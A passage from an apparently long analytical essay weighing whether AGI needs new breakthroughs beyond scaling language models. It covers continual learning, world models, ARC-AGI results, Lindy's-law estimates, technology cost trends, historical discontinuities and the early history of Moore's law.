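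Companies mostly leave the model's parameters unchanged and let it read and write notes instead. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who have never played. Each student leaves after the first mistake, and the next gets the teacher's notes on what went wrong. However good the notes became, no student would learn to play from them.

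Long notes also take a lot of computation. LLMs use the Transformer design, whose central operation, attention, compares every token in the input with every other, so doubling the input's length quadruples the work. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach argues that this is a structural limit which better data and more compute cannot remove. He cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that rests on a widely accepted but unproven conjecture about computation. Even if the conjecture is true, the proof concerns only the amount of computation required, which a company may be willing to pay for.

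How much this gap matters probably depends on the kind of work. Programmers write down most of what a newcomer to a project needs to know, and the time horizons METR measures grew from seconds to many hours without any solution to catastrophic forgetting. But METR's tasks are short enough for a model to keep the relevant history in its notes, so they give little evidence about jobs that take a person a year to learn.

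Sutskever thinks companies have the wrong goal because they expect a finished system to emerge from training. By that standard, he says, a person is not an AGI either, since people lack a lot of knowledge and learn what they need. His alternative, quoted in The Decoder, is "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would learn each profession after release.

### Learning from few examples

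The Transformer article's author learned to drive in 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven more than 130,000 times as far on real roads. This ratio overstates how much more practice the system needed, because its total includes miles driven after it was already good enough to carry passengers. The ratio also leaves out the years the author had spent watching traffic as a passenger. The gap is still large after generous corrections for both.

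Sutskever explained to Patel why reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after pre-training, is so slow. A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to work through a problem, and it learns nothing until a grader scores the final answer. Training then applies that one score to every step, including bad steps in a successful attempt. A value function would help by estimating along the way how well the attempt is going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game.

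Sutskever suspects that emotions act as a value function in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions to a brain injury but could still speak well and solve puzzles. The man took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. But Sutskever did not claim that a value function was the missing discovery. He said that anything a developer can do with one is possible without one, only more slowly. He thinks the deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he would not say publicly how he hopes to fix it.

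People can learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and Sutskever takes this as a sign that the brain has a better learning method, which engineers could in principle find. He accepts that evolution did most of the learning for old skills such as seeing and walking, so people only seem to learn these quickly. But mathematics and programming are much too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically.

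Sutskever says that people learn from a tiny fraction of a model's data, but Yann LeCun says that they receive far more data than a model does, and in a richer form. In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10^15 bytes. That is about 50 times the text used to train a large model at the time, which came to about 2×10^13 bytes. Both men could be partly right, since much of what the eyes send is repetitive. But Sutskever's view suggests that models need a better way of learning, while LeCun's suggests that they need a better source of data.

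### Models of the physical world

"We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," LeCun said before he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. He thinks a machine needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets it predict the results of an action. It could learn one by predicting video, as LLMs predict text, but an ordinary predictive model has to predict every pixel. In a video of a car passing a tree, it would have to predict the position of each leaf, which is impossible and wouldn't help with driving.

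LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) avoids this by predicting a summary of the scene. Training works as follows:

1. The developer hides part of a video.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible part into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it.
3. A second encoder makes an embedding of the hidden part.
4. Another network, the predictor, uses the first embedding to estimate the second.
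5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the estimate closer to the real embedding.

Because the model compares summaries, the encoders can omit the leaves and keep the car. But they could also get a perfect score by giving every video the same embedding, which would be useless. Meta's engineers prevented this in their V-JEPA models by not training the second encoder directly. Its parameters are a slowly updated average of the first encoder's.

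To control a robot, engineers also give the predictor a proposed action. A planning program tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the embedding of a goal image. The robot carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In 2025, Meta reported that robots using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it falls far short of the general planning LeCun wants. According to Transformer, he hopes such models will eventually represent cause and effect outside the physical world too, so that a machine could break a goal such as entering a new market into steps.

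LeCun's position fits the idea of an undiscovered ingredient less well than Sutskever's. He has published his candidate method, and if it works, the remaining task is mostly to develop it and scale it up, which other companies could also do. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for massive models that simulate the world. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts that world models matter for robotics, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, but he thinks the evidence clearly supports scaling LLMs further.

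LeCun has also argued since 2023 that LLMs have a flaw which no amount of training can remove. They write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P = (1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is right less than once in 20,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Models trained to reason at length often notice an error and go back, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. The argument is therefore less convincing now than when he made it, unlike his complaint about physical understanding.

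Rich Sutton reached a conclusion close to LeCun's by a different route. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say, when they should learn to predict what will happen. They have no goal in the world and get no feedback from it, so nothing corrects them. R&D World reports that Sutton wrote to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to praise his long criticism of LLMs, and describes this as a reversal by the man who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. It is less of a reversal than it seems, because *The Bitter Lesson* favoured methods that learn for themselves over methods that rely on human expertise, and a model trained on human writing relies heavily on that expertise.

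### Unfamiliar problems

Another objection is that neural networks fail on problems unlike those in their training data. The most persistent form of this objection comes from Marcus, who traces it to his own work in 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. Anyone who saw the examples would conclude that the output equals the input, but when Marcus gave the networks an odd number, they got the final digit wrong. Training in these networks adjusted the parameters for the last output digit separately from the others, and because that digit was 0 in every example, the networks learned to always output 0 there.

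Marcus thinks the underlying weakness remains, even though today's models are vastly larger and few everyday requests fall outside their training data. In an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society, reported by R&D World, he gave examples such as image generators that draw five hands when asked for three. As a remedy, he proposes a hybrid of several specialised parts, because he thinks the mind works that way.

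Sutskever described the same weakness to Patel with an analogy. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so. Developers gather every competition problem they can find and generate more. He suspects that they also choose training exercises with the public tests in mind, somewhat unintentionally. This could explain why a model with excellent test scores can fix one bug, introduce a second, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

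Altman's best reply is that an OpenAI model recently disproved a mathematical conjecture that capable people had long failed to resolve. He took this as clear evidence that LLMs can find new knowledge. It does rule out the strongest version of the objection, since the disproof could not have been in the training data. But Marcus says only that models "can often have problems" with unfamiliar material, and a few striking successes do not contradict that. Altman himself said that LLMs seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need a lot of judgement.

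Marcus has been less careful about trends. In the same 2025 talk, he argued that scaling laws had already ended, comparing them with Moore's law, which he said had run out, and pointing to the disappointing launches of Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The comparison is sound, since both are observed regularities and either could end, but it doesn't show that scaling laws have ended. METR's measurements in 2026 did not show the trend fading.

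### The ARC-AGI tests

The computer scientist François Chollet designed a test to distinguish practiced skill from the ability to handle something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

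Each puzzle in François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so extensive reading gives little advantage.

For several years scaling hardly helped. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the contest's cost limit and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced it. He attributed the result to the new way in which o3 worked through each puzzle as it solved it.

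Scores rose faster on later versions of the test. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has grid puzzles that combine several rules. The best score verified by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and loses marks for taking many more actions than people need. People can complete all the games. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent at the launch and 62.7 per cent in September.

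ARC Prize got the second figure by running GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps track of what has happened. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, leaving almost nothing to gain. ARC Prize uses the 62.7 per cent figure for comparisons with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

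Believers in scaling can point out that sceptics chose these tasks because LLMs were bad at them, and that companies then solved them within months. Sceptics can reply that at least the first success depended on a new idea as well as more compute, as Chollet's remark about o3 implies. They can also reply that once a test is famous, companies can generate thousands of similar puzzles to train on, as Sutskever's first student would. Companies can do this even though ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles secret, because the style of the puzzles is known.

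The first answer is fair, but it helps the sceptics less than it may seem to, because the new idea arrived quickly and inside the existing companies. The second probably explains part of the gain on version 2, but it explains less of the gain on version 3, where a player has to learn each game while playing it. The gap between Astra's two scores is relevant to learning after training. The model's parameters were the same for both scores, so better handling of its memory caused the gap. Engineers evidently did not need a new way of learning for games of this length.

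Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard justifies making new tests as long as he can find such tasks. But each version that LLMs solve makes it harder to argue that they cannot deal with novelty at all. The remaining doubts concern abilities that a short game does not measure, such as learning a trade over months.

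### How widely researchers share the doubt

Sceptics most often cite a survey in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76 per cent of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Several headlines about the survey, including The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mention only language models, but the question covered all current AI approaches.

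The survey had 475 respondents. About 20 per cent were students, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76 per cent probably represents fewer than 475 people. People with strong views on AGI may have been keener to answer.

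AAAI's members also have long ties to older methods. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That view was much less common at the companies building LLMs. The survey is good evidence that many academic researchers were sceptical in or shortly before early 2025, but most of the ARC-AGI results came later, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

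The heads of AI companies disagree. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said there is about an even chance that scaling existing methods will be enough without further breakthroughs. Marcus has overstated Hassabis's doubts by counting him among those who have lost faith in scaling.

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (March 2026), Marcus read a concession into Altman's bet that "there is another new architecture to find" which would bring as big a gain as Transformers did over LSTMs, the older networks they replaced. Marcus contrasted this with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

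Altman seems to have made the remark in February, at a student hackathon at Stanford. He was answering a question about which neglected area of AI might suddenly take off, and he added that current models had become clever enough to help with the search. His remark shows that he expects a large discovery, but he did not say that AGI depended on finding a new architecture. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told the audience AGI would exist by the time students then in their second year graduated, which gave existing methods little more than two years. In a later talk at Stanford, he called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided".

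### What a missing discovery implies about dates

Many people conclude that if the sceptics are right and AGI needs a discovery, it must be far away. Marcus, for example, argues that companies should not be spending trillions of dollars on data centres for a goal that scaling will not reach.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, applies this reasoning more carefully than most. It defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95 per cent of economic activity, and assumes that this requires several more breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models, probably including continuous learning and a way to use knowledge that exists only in the world. By its count, the two years from GPT-4 to o3 produced arguably one such breakthrough, so several more should take at least twice as long. That makes AGI before the end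 of 2028 hard to imagine without unusual luck. In its slow scenario, breakthroughs of this size come only every few years, AI at most doubles the speed of researchers' search for them, and AI has not overturned the economy by 2035.

The method is sensible, but it depends on how many discoveries are missing and how often they come, and nobody can measure either. If two are missing and one comes each year, the wait is two years, but if five are missing and one comes every three years, it is fifteen. Some sceptics share Scott Alexander's view that the wait could be short. Sutskever told Patel that a machine able to learn as well as a person might be five to twenty years away, and in 2025 Hassabis expected AGI within five to ten years.

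A different conclusion is that the date is unknowable and AGI might come with little warning. A discovery with a long expected wait can still come soon. If a discovery is equally likely to happen at any moment and takes 20 years on average, it has about a 5 per cent chance of happening in the coming year and a 22 per cent chance within five years. If nobody has made it after ten years, the expected wait is still 20 more years.

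In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there will be no agreed sign that AGI is close, because people who lack the key idea can't easily tell whether they are two years from solving a problem or fifty. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi gave odds of nine to one against a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he ran the first one himself. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong. Plenty of people who thought an invention was distant have been right, but their predictions are seldom quoted. The examples show that an expert's sense that an invention is far off is weak evidence, but not that it is worthless.

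In *Foom & Doom* (2025), the neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes expects that LLMs will fall short of superintelligence and that a different kind of system, which learns roughly as the brain does, will reach it. The human cortex uses fairly uniform circuitry to learn skills as different as chess and engineering, so he infers that its learning method is relatively simple. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, researchers might need no more than 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. The system might also run on modest hardware, which would let a small group build it.

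The history of LLMs is evidence against such a short gap. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and companies then spent years and billions of dollars turning it into today's models. Byrnes's answer depends on the brain's method being so much more efficient that a system using it would not need that much time and money, and nobody can check this before someone builds one. But if he is right, time horizons and scaling laws would give almost no warning, because they measure progress in a different kind of system.

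## The case that breakthroughs arrive at a regular rate

Some forecasters accept Popper's point that nobody can describe a discovery in advance, but think they can still estimate when one will come. They reason like an insurer, who can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. If they are right, a forecaster can agree with LeCun that LLMs are the wrong route to AGI and still estimate when it will arrive.

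An insurer can predict its total fire losses because it covers many houses, no single fire costs very much, and a fire in one town rarely starts one in another. Discoveries do not always meet these conditions.

### Why many small discoveries make a smooth trend

Suppose a technology gains an average of 100 points a year from discoveries that come at random and independently of each other.

- If each discovery adds 1 point, about 100 come in a year. The number typically varies by its square root, which is 10, so most years bring between 90 and 110 points.
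- If each discovery adds 100 points, one comes in an average year. About 37 per cent of years bring nothing, and 26 per cent bring two or more discoveries.
- If each discovery adds 1,000 points, one comes in an average decade. About 90 per cent of years bring nothing, and so do 37 per cent of decades.

The long-run average is the same in all three cases, but last year's gain is a good guide to next year's only in the first. Even there, one big discovery can make the yearly total hard to predict. Suppose a year's 100 small discoveries add up to about 100 points, and there is also an even chance of a single discovery worth another 100. The total will be near 100 or near 200, and counting the small discoveries does not help predict which. The ups and downs also fail to cancel if the discoveries all depend on the same funding or chip supply, because a shortage then slows them all at once.

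*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers on AI beyond the human level, attributes the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. If so, efficiency resembles the first case, and extrapolating it makes sense. But the arithmetic applies to a quantity that every discovery increases a little, not to a goal that requires one particular discovery. Sutskever expects that scaling will keep bringing steady improvement but that something important will still be missing.

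### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil argues that large discoveries can make a steady trend too, as long as each one arrives when the last reaches its limits. His favourite example is computing hardware, where engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep the vacuum inside. Computer makers then switched to transistors, which work on a different principle. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil generalized that every paradigm follows an S-curve and levels off, and a new invention then continues the growth.

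Kurzweil (2002), in *Where will technology lead us?*, described plotting 49 famous computing devices from the previous century on one graph. Computing power grew exponentially through his five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth, and he expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

A series of S-curves produces steady growth only if each new paradigm is ready when the previous one reaches its limit. Suppose each paradigm multiplies performance a thousandfold over 20 years. If the next one always starts immediately, growth averages 41 per cent a year. A ten-year delay before each successor would leave performance flat for a decade between paradigms and lower the average to 26 per cent. In remarks published by Edge, Kurzweil explained that the transistor was available when vacuum tubes reached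 their limit because manufacturers already used it in radios and other small niches.

The history of computing is good evidence that a trend can continue after one method ends. It is weaker evidence that the next method will be ready, because Kurzweil studied a field in which successors did arrive. He also picked famous machines, and a machine that fell far below the curve was less likely to become famous. And he decided in hindsight what to count as a paradigm. He counted relays and electromechanical calculators as one each, but half a century of very different techniques for manufacturing integrated circuits as a single paradigm.

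### Any one of many routes

In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern offers a reason why successors turn up so often. Gwern argues that critics of a technology tend to find one step that looks too hard and conclude that the whole project will fail, but engineers can often go around that step, approximate it or do without it, so they fail only if every route fails. People who wanted to fly did not have to copy a bird's wing, because balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all worked. The Manhattan Project's leaders faced formidable obstacles with every method of refining the material for a bomb, but they pursued several methods in parallel and needed only one to succeed.

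The arithmetic is simple if the routes are independent. With n routes that each have a probability p of working, the probability that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten independent routes to a goal each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. A critic could examine all ten, correctly expect each one to fail, and still be wrong to conclude that the goal won't be reached.

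Gwern accepts that the argument fails if a law of physics blocks every route. It also fails if all the routes depend on the same difficult step, because adding more routes then hardly helps. For example, Gwern compares two ways to produce a human genome designed for particular traits. One is to select embryos over many generations in a laboratory. This requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective way to do that. The other is to build the genome from scratch, for which chemists have many competing methods. Gwern bet on building the genome, although embryo selection had a considerable head start.

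It is hard to say which of these cases AGI resembles. If every route needs a way to keep learning without catastrophic forgetting, the routes share a bottleneck, but if good notes, frequent retraining and a new learning method are alternatives, any one of them might be enough. Gwern's examples also come mostly from projects that worked. By contrast, physicists have tried many designs for fusion power since the 1950s, and none has yet led to a commercial power station.

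### How long until the next paradigm

Scott Alexander uses the third position to estimate how long the wait will be. His Astral Codex Ten post lists the landmarks that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He treats these as a family tree and asks how far back AGI would branch off from LLMs. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. LeCun thinks LLMs are the wrong path but expects the right one to stay within deep learning, so his view requires a discovery about as large as the Transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might take a discovery as large as deep learning itself.

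Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The Transformer is nine years old, so he expects nine more years before a discovery as big as the Transformer, and 16 years before one as big as deep learning.

The reasoning behind these figures assumes that we know nothing about where we are in the gap between two paradigms. Call the length of the whole gap G and the time already past T. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, the fraction T/G is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A wait of more than t further years means that G is greater than T + t, or in other words that T/G is less than T/(T + t). The probability of this is

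P(wait > t) = T/(T + t)

For the Transformer, T is 9. The probability of waiting more than three years for a successor is 9/12, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of one within three years. The probability of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The probability of waiting more than 27 years is 9/36, or 25 per cent.

| Last discovery of the same size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | 25% chance of more than |
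|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander bases his conclusion on the early tail of the forecast. He argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough like the Transformer or deep learning should give a 25 per cent chance to its arrival within three to five years, which is about when people who believe in LLMs expect AGI anyway. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the need for a new paradigm as a reason to stop worrying. But the same rule and data also give a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 to 48 years. A reader who sees only the early tail might expect a short wait and miss how uncertain the forecast is.

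Lindy's law does not assume that breakthroughs arrive at a fixed rate. If they did, with a median wait of nine years, the chance of waiting more than 27 years would be 12.5 per cent, half of what Lindy's law gives. Under Lindy's law, the median wait also grows as time passes instead of staying constant. If nothing has replaced the Transformer by 2035, the median wait from then will be another 18 years.

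Alexander asks about one discovery, but many sceptics think several are missing. Suppose AGI needs k independent discoveries, each as large as the Transformer, and researchers look for all of them in parallel. If each has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within nine years, the chance that all of them do is 1/2^k, or 25 per cent for two discoveries and 12.5 per cent for three. The median wait rises from nine years for one discovery to about 22 for two and 35 for three, and the chance of having all of them within three years falls from 25 per cent to about 6 and 1.6 per cent. These figures are too pessimistic if the same cause, such as better AI assistants, would speed up every search. Gwern's question matters more than the exact age of the Transformer, because needing two discoveries instead of one halves the chance of success within nine years, while having two alternative routes raises it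 from 50 to 75 per cent.

The choice of landmarks matters just as much. In 1970, three years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given an even chance of a successor by 1973 and a 7 per cent chance of waiting 40 years. The next entry on Alexander's list came 40 years later, in 2010. But he leaves out backpropagation, the method for training many-layered networks that researchers popularised in 1986, and the LSTM of 1997. Including them would have split the 43-year gap after 1967 into gaps of 19, 11 and 13 years. Few people in 2017 could have known that the Transformer belonged on such a list, and its successor may already exist unrecognised.

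Another objection is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each new paradigm should take longer to find than the last. Alexander replies that growing fields also gain researchers, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace. He expects progress to go even faster once AI does research too, so he calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on the wait. He gives no measurements to show that the time between advances stays constant. Lindy's law is also not an upper bound, because it allows a one-in-four chance of a wait longer than 27 years, though its median estimate may well be too late.

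### Cost trends in 53 technologies

A list of six landmarks is too short to test whether unforeseeable inventions add up to a predictable trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this with cost records for technologies as different as transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They modelled cost with a random walk:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

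- y_t is the logarithm of the technology's cost in year t.
- μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper.
- n_t is a random shock, which stands for all the inventions, shortages and mistakes of that year.

In this model, a shock changes the cost permanently. After an unusually good year, a forecaster should project the same rate of decline from the new, lower cost and not expect a return to the old trend line.

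The forecaster has to estimate μ from past changes, so forecasts go wrong for two reasons. If the estimate uses the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows the further ahead the forecaster extends the trend. With data on five yearly changes, the typical forecast error is about three times as large at 20 years as at five, whereas with unlimited past data it would be only twice as large.

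Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year using only earlier data and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, once they had allowed for good and bad years to come in runs. Without that allowance, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The method gave roughly a 5 per cent chance that solar panels, whose cost had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

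Knowing how much manufacturers have produced hardly improves such forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, found that forecasts based on cumulative production did only slightly better than forecasts based on time, and that the two usually erred in the same direction.

This is the best evidence for the third position, because it covers many technologies and the forecasts could have failed. But the test used some hindsight, because the two researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their full records, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster does not know whether a young technology will show clear improvement. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. This would be expected if easy discoveries come first, although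 few of the records are long enough to test it properly.

The results also suggest wide margins of error for AI forecasts. The technologies that improved fastest were the most erratic, and a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is faster than that of any of the 53 technologies. If efficiency is as erratic as this pattern implies, a five-year forecast from ten years of data would typically miss by a factor of about ten in either direction, or roughly two years of progress. More importantly, Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of things that people already knew how to make. Their method could help estimate g, the rate at which effective compute grows, but not R, the amount that transformative AI requires.

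### How often progress jumps

A random walk treats big and small shocks alike, so it helps to know how often a single event has carried a technology far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected cases and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years' progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers classed a jump as large if it was at least 100 years, and as robust if they judged that it clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

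*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them (32 per cent). Ten events accounted for all of these discontinuities. The paper gives the number of trends as 37 in the introduction and 38 later, with the same percentage.

AI Impacts (2019) treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because the group started with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes an independent look at 50 technologies, 12 of which had a big discontinuity. Its author assumed that a third of these would survive closer study, which would leave 8 per cent.

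Even in trends that the group chose because they contained jumps, large robust discontinuities accounted for only 14 per cent of total progress on average. They were rarer in measures of how well a technology did its main job than in measures of a single feature, such as the size of a ship. The *Great Eastern* of 1858, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years.

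Anyone watching the right trend could have foreseen some of the jumps. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they could not compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Two pilots managed this in 1919, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks a forecaster could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles by following the speed of rockets. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, depended on newly discovered physics, and they raised the power of explosives per unit of weight from about twice that of TNT to about 4,500 times.

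There was no clear case of a sudden jump in AI performance. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stood out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped to start the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries, though there were just two years of results to compare it with. A new paradigm can evidently begin without a jump in performance, but it might still change how fast performance grows afterwards.

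### Forecasting past a new paradigm

Alexander's second argument would make the date of the next paradigm less important. As long as LLMs improve with scale, he says, the leading companies will not risk trying anything else. If scaling stalls, they will spend a few confused months testing alternatives they already have, and then progress will resume where it stopped, at the same rate. Extrapolating from LLMs would therefore give roughly the right forecast even if LLMs never become AGI. He does not expect developing the new method to cause a long delay. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up to the computing power they now have.

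Google DeepMind researchers agree with him about the incentives. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they argue that research on an unproven paradigm is riskier, takes longer to pay off and threatens the value of what companies have already built. But they point out that existing data centres and engineers' skills suit the current paradigm, so a rival paradigm would use them less efficiently. A delay of a few months therefore looks optimistic. The Manhattan Project's leaders funded several routes at once, whereas AI companies put most of their money into one, and the alternatives may be untested at a large scale. The delay would depend on the method. LeCun's JEPA models run on the same kinds of chips as LLMs, but a system that imitated the electrical spikes of brain cells might need new hardware.

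The claim that progress would resume at the same rate has even less support. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking. Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at low temperatures, are one example. Physicists had been raising the highest working temperature by about 0.4 degrees a year. After they discovered a new family of ceramic superconductors in the 1980s, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times as fast.

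Genewein and colleagues conclude that predicting true paradigm shifts in AI and their effects is "near impossible". Like Alexander, they expect such shifts mainly when researchers can get no more out of the current paradigm, but unlike him, they do not think anyone can say what would follow. They think evolutions of the current paradigm, which many researchers are already working on, are easier to anticipate.

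Their own examples show how hard it is to tell evolutions from paradigm shifts. They class continual learning as an evolution, although it is close to what Sutskever thinks is missing. They put world models, which LeCun wants, in both categories. Giving AI agents robust internal models is an evolution, while building systems around explicit world models might be a paradigm shift. If the missing pieces are evolutions, a forecaster has some reason to expect current trends to continue through them. If they are paradigm shifts, Lindy's law might still give a rough range of dates for when they will arrive, but not a rate of progress afterwards.

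## How chip makers kept miniaturisation on schedule

Genewein and colleagues expect evolutions of a known method to be easier to predict than paradigm shifts. Moore's law is the longest-running example. According to *How ASML Got EUV*, the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a chip has doubled every year or every few years since about 1960, as chip makers shrank them from around 10,000 nanometres in the early 1970s to between 20 and 60 today. People often cite this trend as proof that progress in computing is predictable. Whether it supports forecasts about AI depends on why it was so regular.

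### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, made his first forecast in *Electronics* magazine in 1965. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) explains that his argument was about cost. Processing a silicon wafer costs about the same however many components it holds, so packing in more components makes each one cheaper. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number of components. Moore plotted five data points and found that this number had doubled every year. He saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which would take chips from 50 or 60 components in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. According to *Moore on Moore*, he later said he was only trying to show that the technology had a future.

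The forecast proved quite accurate. By then Moore had co-founded Intel, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into three factors:

- Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20.
- Finer lines contributed a factor of about 32.
- "Device and circuit cleverness" contributed the remaining factor of about 100. Designers had learned, for example, to waste less of the surface on insulation and wiring.

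The number of components on a chip had doubled about 16 times, and cleverer circuit and device design accounted for more than six of those doublings. Moore thought designers had nearly exhausted such improvements and could get at most another factor of four from them. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s.

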